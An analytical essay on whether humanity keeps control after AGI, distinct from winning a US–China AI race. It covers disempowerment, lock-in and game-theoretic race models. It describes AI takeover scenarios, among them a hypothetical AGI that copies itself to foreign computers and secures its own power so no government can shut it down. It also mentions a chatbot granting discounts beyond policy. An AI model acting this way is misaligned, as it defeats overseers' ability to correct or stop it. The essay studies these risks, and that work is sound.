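# Human control of the future after AGI, as a problem distinct from winning the AI race

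## What is human control of the future, and how does it differ from winning a race?

Human control of the future is people's continuing ability to set, reach and change their civilisation's goals. It has become a practical subject because several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Much writing on AI strategy is about which country or company will build AGI first. Whether people will still have this control afterwards is a separate question, whoever builds it first.

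In an AI race, the competitors' main aim is to reach AGI or superintelligence before their rivals. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. President Donald Trump put the idea this way: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues oppose racing and see three dangers in it: a rival may pull ahead, the contest may set off a war, and people may lose control of their future to systems much cleverer than they are. Earlier arms races also had losers and wars, but none produced a weapon that might take control of the winner.

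In theory, who wins the AI race and who controls the future are independent questions. The table gives one hypothetical case for each combination of answers, from the standpoint of the United States with China as its rival.

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **United States first** | An American laboratory builds AGI. Congress limits what the systems may do. Voters dislike the result and elect a new government, which changes the rules, and the systems follow the new ones. | An American laboratory builds AGI. Agencies and firms hand it budgets, purchasing and defence planning. Ten years later a new government orders a change of course, and nobody is left who can carry it out. |
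| **China first** | A Chinese laboratory builds AGI. Washington has to accept Beijing's terms on trade and security. People in Beijing still make the decisions, and their successors can make different ones. | A Chinese laboratory builds AGI. The system copies itself to computers abroad and secures its own power supply. Neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. |

Ranking outcomes by which country reaches AGI first gives a different order from ranking them by whether humans keep control. If China came first and people in Beijing kept control, Americans would lose a great deal, but humans would still be making decisions that later humans could undo. If the United States came first and then lost control, its government could not use its victory. Which people hold control, and whether they should, is a further dispute. In practice, who wins and whether humans keep control may well affect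 each other, since haste can crowd out the safety work that control depends on.

Human control also has to last. A post-AGI equilibrium is a stable arrangement of power among people, institutions and AIs once AGI exists. Researchers met in July 2025 to look for one in which people do well. They asked in their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, which good equilibria are stable, "if any". David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped convene the meeting, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

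### Control over what?

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. Most writers apply the word only to AI systems, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to economies, states and cultures. The wider use is helpful here because people can keep control of one of these systems while losing control of another.

Control over a single AI system means that its operators can direct it, correct it and switch it off. Control over an institution means that people can change what a company, ministry or market does. Control over civilisation's long-run course means that people's decisions still have some real influence on what humanity becomes over the centuries.

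People can lose control of an AI system and still control the institution that uses it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects many small cases of lost control. In one, Air Canada's chatbot offered customers discounts that company policy did not allow, but the company continued to run the airline.

Human oversight can also fail when an AI tool does more or less what its user wants. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, someone had asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan, and the tool supplied one. The firm's four-stage approval process failed. Seven people took part, but some signed off without opening the attachments,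 and somebody reportedly added the offending line later without submitting it for approval. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost their job.

Institutions can all be working while civilisation drifts. Every government might command its own army and its own AI, yet automate a little faster because its neighbours do, leading to an outcome that none of them chose. Humanity is an odd candidate for control because, as Chin and colleagues observe, it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no machinery designed to steer it. It can still sometimes steer itself, though slowly and unevenly. After scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. Humanity therefore has some control to lose, although some writers conclude that it never had any.

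### Setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues wrote their paper because much of the literature on "loss of control" never explains what control is. Writers who do define the loss usually mean that people fail to constrain an AI. Chin and colleagues instead define control in terms of people's goals. People are in control if they can set goals they could plausibly attain and then attain them reliably. The goals must also take effort, so nobody controls the sunrise, even though the sun will rise tomorrow. Nobody controls winning the lottery either, because no honest player can win it reliably. Controlling one thing may also not be enough to attain a goal that depends on others, as when a farmer has complete control of his fields but goes hungry after a good harvest because he cannot cook.

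So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI-generated fake evidence could overwhelm the courts even if no AI were in charge of them. People can also stay in control without directing every AI, as long as they can still decide on the things they care about and get them.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control. Suppose a country hands its food supply to an AI system, which orders seed, sets planting schedules, buys imports, routes lorries and decides when to open the grain reserve. Harvests improve and prices fall. Do the people of that country control their food supply?

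Ministers control the food system only if they can set and change its goals. Parliament might want cheap bread in one decade and fewer pesticides in the next. The importance of a goal can also change, as when securing food goes from a routine matter to a strategic one in a crisis. If long contracts, tangled software and lost expertise together prevent ministers from changing the system's targets, the country has lost this part of control, even though the system still feeds everyone.

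They also need a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The AI runs such a loop to manage fields and warehouses. The ministry needs another to control the AI, with its own harvest surveys and hospital records, staff who can interpret them, and a way to move grain. A ministry that sees the country only through the system's dashboard will learn of a shortage only when the system reports one.

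Control also requires capacity, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described as requisite variety: whoever wants to hold a system steady needs enough different responses to match the disturbances that can hit it. A boiler built for mild winters can't control a room's temperature in a blizzard. A food supply might face a drought, a closed port or a crop disease, and a country whose system has settled on the single highest-yielding strain of wheat could lose the whole harvest to one blight. Planning software can have the same weakness, because if one model plans every region, its mistakes affect all of them at once.

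Chin and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a full grain reserve doesn't help if a software rule keeps it shut until it is too late. People's skills also count as capacity, and they can fade. In one randomised trial that the paper cites, participants who lost their AI assistant without warning solved 57 per cent of a set of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent among participants who had never had one. Solving fractions is very different from running a harvest by hand, but the result should still concern a ministry that plans to take over in an emergency.

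The last requirement is that the parts work toward compatible goals. If one module holds down purchasing costs and another maximises export revenue, each can hit its target while a town goes short. Goals can also conflict across time, as when a farmer in a famine eats the grain he needs for next year's planting. Stricter rules only partly solve the problem. Chin and colleagues argue that enforced alignment tends to reduce capacity, because a component that may act only in approved ways has fewer ways to respond to a surprise.

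One weakness of this account of control is that it lets whoever sets a goal judge what counts as plausible and as reliable, so a population that had come to want exactly what its food system supplied would seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by treating goals that drift away from someone's deeper values as a failure of alignment, and they name recommendation algorithms as one possible cause. But somebody has to notice the drift, and people whose wants have already shifted are badly placed to do so.

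### Forms and degrees of disempowerment

Disempowerment is the loss of human influence, and different kinds of it raise different concerns. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over people from power to do things. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent to that power and benefit from it. Bales calls illegitimate power over others domination. Some philosophers think the mere ability to control people is enough for domination, but Bales concentrates on cases where the ruler uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build a decent life, with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

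In the country with the automated food supply, a system would dominate people if it withheld food from anyone who refused to work for it. It would incapacitate them if it converted so much farmland to data centres that families could not eat. It would disenfranchise them if it fed everyone well but left humans with no say in what the country grew, built or became.

Of these, disenfranchisement is the closest to losing control of the future, and it can leave daily life untouched. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would flourish on Earth but have no say over nearly everything beyond it. He accepts that some readers will not want to call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open. He also counts decisions made at the whim of one dictator as human decisions, so humanity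 would not be disenfranchised under a single ruler, however that ruler treated everyone else.

Bales asks what would follow if AI systems acquired great power. He argues that large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes much more plausible if some of those systems pursue goals that span long periods and vast resources, but he finds the existing arguments for such strong assumptions speculative. His three categories are useful even to people who share his doubts, because they do not require a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence as AI replaces human work and judgement in many small steps, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

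The loss varies in degree as well as in kind. In relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. Economic growth would look excellent, which could make the shift hard to notice. They draw a cultural parallel with the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before, though their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains that keep them alive.

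The paper illustrates the absolute case with cattle on an industrial farm, which feeds and houses them by means they neither understand nor influence. The image is slightly awkward because the category is about basic needs, and the cattle are fed. But they cannot secure their own feed, and that seems to be the better dividing line. A population that lives on provision it could not demand, replace or do without has lost control of its basic needs, even if no one has gone hungry.

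### When a loss becomes permanent

Most losses of control are temporary. A lorry driver might skid on a wet road, slow down and still arrive. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system, then saw service get worse in unusual cases. It committed to rehiring staff, which was possible because there were still people to hire.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define disempowerment as permanent when humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people survive and prosper. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people may hand over many decisions and still have the right to take them back, a replacement for the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

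Thirty years later, the parliament in the food example might still have the right to retire the system but have lost the practical ability to do so. The last human planners would have died or forgotten their trade, the seed catalogue would exist only in a form that the system can use, and nobody would know how to feed the cities through the first winter without it. This is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse, and it can happen without any law forbidding the reversal.

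Much depends on what counts as "realistic", and nobody can know in advance that a loss of control will be permanent. People can, however, test whether they are still able to regain control, for instance by running one province without the system for a season. It is better to test early, because the damage may not build up evenly. In discussing how small losses of control spread upwards, Chin and colleagues note that the *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five.

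### Survival without control

Survival does not guarantee control, or vice versa. People might live comfortably for centuries with no say in where civilisation was going, as they do in Bales's galaxy. They could also destroy themselves while fully in charge, in a nuclear war that human leaders ordered.

Losing control could still endanger survival. People who care whether humanity continues make many important decisions today, and Bales points out that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues add that human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and that an economy that no longer needed people could put the land and energy to other uses. Neither argument depends on machines being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's remark about someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without any malice towards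 ants.

The claim that losing control would lead to extinction needs a separate argument. People live across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people who have lost control cannot correct the next serious mistake, whoever or whatever makes it. If the food system in the example misjudged a blight, ministers might see the famine coming but be unable to change the plan.

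## Why is being first held to matter most?

People who want to race would object to treating victory and control as separate questions. They think a country that comes second will soon control nothing, so it must win before it can shape the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that a racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

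### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He starts with military power, arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make decades of progress in weapons research in a few years. His example of such a gap in battle is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had far better sensors, aircraft and guided weapons. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

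Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. A few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its launchers.

On this view, holding back would not help because China would carry on. Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese factories could already make good enough chips. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. He doubts that a treaty would hold. The arms control of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI decides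 the outcome, a country could secure that lead by breaking the treaty.

Aschenbrenner then argues that a Chinese victory could be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots that always obey would remove that risk, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Almost every human would have lost control under such a regime, although it would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense. Aschenbrenner says his argument does not depend on American values being better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still find and correct its mistakes. Somebody who cares about human control above everything else could accept that reasoning.

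If these claims are all true, a country that comes second gains nothing from having been careful. Its own systems might be perfectly safe, but its future would depend on how much restraint the winner chose to show.

Aschenbrenner treats the danger of losing control to AI as a further reason to race. He argues that with a two-year lead, the United States could "cash in" parts of the lead by stopping for six months during an intelligence explosion or moving much of its computing power to alignment research. A two-month lead would be too short for either. In his account, once American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

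Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but add two arguments its supporters could use. First, if aligned AGI can cure diseases, it is better to have it sooner. Second, alignment researchers may need very capable systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI would also slow their research.

### What counts as winning

For Aschenbrenner, winning means a lead long enough to dominate China's military and still leave time for safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a broader aim in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and build AI quickly. It would use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting its terms. The coalition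 might need only a temporary advantage at first, though Amodei hopes it could become durable, an "eternal 1991".

He does not assume that victory abroad would settle the contest between democracy and autocracy within each country. In a later essay, which The Decoder summarised, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it harms American security whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

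The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, so winning here means possessing AGI. The commission advises Congress, where both parties were eager to outcompete China, Axios (2025) reported. According to MeriTalk, the commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Manhattan Project is a strange comparison for systems that could make decisions themselves, since an atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it.

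In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*, and called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. Much of what the plan hopes to win is commercial. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a race needs a finishing line, and nobody speaks of a GDP race. Commercial competition is less like a race because a country that leads the market one year can lose its lead the next.

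President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins" without defining either use of "wins". He posted it in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). In the same post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Control after the victory would then depend on the judgement of whoever was president, and on the AI systems obeying that person.

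### Would the first AGI be decisive?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what supporters of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. They still think racing is unwise, because misaligned AI is only one of the dangers it makes worse, and a technical solution to alignment would not by itself prevent the others. Whoever controls an aligned AGI might misuse it. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Rapid changes might overload one institution after another until they fail together, or people might gradually hand over power.

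A race also leaves less time to find that solution. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it, so they get less safety work done at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become much less useful, because a developer that fears losing the race is unlikely to stop when a test shows that it should. Halving the time reduces safety work only if other things are equal, and supporters of racing expect AI to do much of the safety research itself. But in a close contest, developers would also want to use that AI labour to build the next system.

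Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether being first would give a decisive advantage. If AI capability were numbered in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching AGI first would be decisive only if the country also had a large lead.

Big leads are hard to keep. Spies can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced states. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance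 gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that expected to be dominated for good might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Aschenbrenner accepts the point about theft and wants strict security at the laboratories. He could also reply that today's gaps are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's systems might improve faster than anyone could copy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this is possible, but answer that an intelligence explosion would also make the systems harder to control, and a country gains no strategic advantage from systems it does not control. This seems to me the strongest part of their case, because it applies in the very scenario that advocates of racing rely on.

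If leads are short, there is less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing. The leader also has less time to use for safety work. An argument for racing that relies on a long lead is weaker for both reasons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their reasoning as numerical payoffs to one country, which depend on whether it and its rival race. Only the order of the payoffs matters to them, not the exact size.

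| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **After doubting that the winner dominates** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **After adding the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A country there does better to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

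In every row, though, a country does better by racing if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether it should. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, a difference the numbers do not capture. Their main answer is that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to do so. Much therefore depends on what China is doing.

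### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, found in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add some circumstantial evidence from 2025: governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many advanced models for anyone to download.

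The House Homeland Security Committee interprets those downloads differently. Its joint report describes China's release of open models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the rest of the world depend on them. Both readings could be right, since China could be competing hard for markets without racing to AGI. Giving models away helps it win customers and influence, but would be an odd way to build a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

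A secret programme would leave little public evidence. Aschenbrenner also predicted only that China would start racing once its leaders understood what was at stake; he did not claim that it was already racing in 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings cannot refute that prediction, but they are compatible with the view that American conduct could affect whether it comes true.

The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now lets Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, finds that the looser controls went against them. Officials who believed that a few months' lead would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let their rival buy the hardware, so the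 sales make more sense if winning means having the most customers.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on governing AI. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that China's leaders could never take the danger seriously. But it is not a policy, and a government that fears losing control may race anyway, as several American companies do.

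### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also question whether China would do nothing while the United States pulled ahead, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

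The leader would also need to be a single decision-maker, and the United States is not one. Its companies compete with each other as well as with China. A laboratory two years ahead of China might be only a month ahead of another laboratory in California, and would be under constant pressure from that closer rival.

Anthropic has long presented itself as wanting both to lead and to be careful. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. On 18 November 2026 critics replied in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and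 the organisers cited the dropped commitments as evidence. Tegmark was among the signatories, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week.

Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone has some force, since a pause that only changed which company was in front might not protect anyone. The company has also not ruled out slowing down with others. In September, according to The New Daily, Amodei proposed a framework for pacing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. But any leader can use the same reason at any time, because somebody less careful is nearly always close behind. The American government could use it too, since stopping for six months would give China that time to gain ground.

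Aschenbrenner could fairly object that the size of the lead matters, and that no company has had the two-year lead he had in mind. Anthropic's decision doesn't show what a company that far ahead would do, but it suggests that promises to pause are easily broken when competitors are close, and racing tends to keep them close.

Governments can reason in the same way. Abiri calls the belief that each extra month of speed helps national security more than oversight could by reducing risk "Regulation Sacrifice". Anyone who held this belief consistently would never slow down to reduce risk, however long their lead. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Supporters said it was necessary to avoid losing to China.

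### A worked example

We can use arithmetic to compare racing with going slower. The numbers below are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Let a future that our side controls be worth 1, one that our rival controls be worth *v*, and one that no human controls be worth 0.

Suppose that racing gives us a 0.7 chance of being first, and that whoever wins has a 0.6 chance of keeping control. Going slower cuts our chance of being first to 0.4 but raises the winner's chance of keeping control to 0.8. The expected values are:

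- Racing: 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) = 0.42 + 0.18*v*
- Going slower: 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*) = 0.32 + 0.48*v*

Racing is better only if 0.10 is greater than 0.30*v*, which means that *v* must be below one third.

| Value of a future the rival controls | Racing | Going slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1/2 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing, if one thinks life under the rival would be almost as bad as losing human control altogether and the other thinks it would be bad but that later generations could improve it. Someone who believed permanent tyranny was worse than no human control would give *v* a negative value and have an even stronger reason to race.

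People who agree about the rival can still disagree about racing if they differ on how much it reduces safety. If the winner had a 0.8 chance of keeping control whether or not it raced, racing would be the better choice for anyone who preferred their own side's victory at all. Aschenbrenner's claim about cashing in a lead lends some support to this assumption. But if racing cut that chance to 0.45, going slower would be better even for someone who saw no value in a future the rival controlled.

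The sum also treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. If our rival slows down somewhat when we do, our chance of being first might fall only to 0.6. Going slower would then be worth 0.48 + 0.32*v*, which is more than racing is worth for every *v* from 0 to 1.

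## Does racing make losing control more likely?

A calculation with invented probabilities can show when racing would be worth its dangers, but not whether racing makes people more likely to lose control. Several researchers have tried to answer the second question by modeling competitors' incentives as simple games in which each player can give up safety for speed. They reach different answers, mainly because they disagree about how a rival responds when a player holds back.

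### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes the oldest of these games. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

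A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when *µ* is small, a team can easily change the result by skimping on safety.

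Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. Both have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. With *n* teams, the gain and the cost balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives:

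*s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *s* is one half, so each team has given up half its safety and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team still wins only half the time. Neither can now do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take the greatest risks. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins and its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, and this is no longer worthwhile once *s* has fallen to Δ/*e*. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

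| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams instead of two** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Hostility halved, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Skill matters twice as much, *µ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. More teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. Less hostility between teams always reduces the danger. To the researchers' surprise, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which counts against the hope that openness will calm a race.

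These results all depend on the assumptions that dropping precautions makes a team faster and that the AI either succeeds or ends in disaster. If people kept partial control after a failure, the failure would be less bad, and teams would take more risks to keep a rival from succeeding. If a failure were only half as bad, then for two teams with *e* = 0.5 and no information, it would be no worse than a rival's success, as in the top row of the table, and the risk would rise from zero to 50 per cent.

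A long lead makes the winner safer. A team that knows it is ahead by at least *e* takes every precaution, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader could use its lead to improve safety. But at full hostility, the lead must equal all the speed a team could gain by abandoning safety, which is three times the average lead between the two teams in the example. Spies can also shrink the lead. If theft cut it from 0.6 to 0.3, the leader's safety would fall from 60 to 30 per cent.

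*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race. When the states are level, both tend to race unless the catastrophe would be very severe. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races on because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A joint pause is easier when the prize for winning is smaller or when there is real doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but readers who distrust the 15 per cent figure can substitute their own.

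### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two assumptions behind the case for racing give reason to expect a race to end badly, even for the country in front. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which requires capabilities to advance too fast for rivals to match and to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.

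The country leading the race might be attacked before it finishes. If an American system could disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to attack the project while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that fell behind regularly turned to military force. The United States could hope that China would not notice the project, but something that large would be hard to hide. It could also hope that China expected to win and so saw no need to attack, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. If Chinese spies stole the work, the American lead would disappear, but stopping them would give China more reason to use force.

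If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely this is in general, but they argue that losing control would be both more likely and worse if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. A system that could defeat every rival's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. An advantage that large would probably require very rapid improvement, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect to make control harder.

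Even if a superintelligence obeyed, it would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army that it would give their country over foreign rivals. A race would make this worse because its developers would have to build it quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, ask how the courts could enforce a ruling against an agency that controlled such a system.

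They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The table uses their numbers, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| **Trust dilemma** | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 is enough to make this a prisoner's dilemma:

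| **Prisoner's dilemma** | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Inspections alone could not prevent a race in the prisoner's dilemma, but they might in the trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country in the trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough to prevent a race.

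How imperfect inspections can be depends on the payoffs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* includes a standard stag hunt with the same payoffs, except that mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10. A country would then need to think the other at least 50 per cent likely to show restraint. Suppose instead that mutual restraint was still worth 10 but racing seemed less dangerous, so that it was worth 7 to a country racing alone and 6 to each country if both raced. The required likelihood would then be 67 per cent. The argument for tolerating weak inspections therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that a race would be disastrous.

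Both sides of the argument are weaker without the assumption that AGI gives a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race. The two countries might still compete for markets, but the trap would have little bearing on that contest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. Katzke and Futerman could accept that if progress were gradual, but hardly if a sudden leap disarmed one side.

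The assumption that states are well informed matters just as much. A government that believed AGI would be a powerful weapon, but didn't believe humans could lose control of it, would think it was in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

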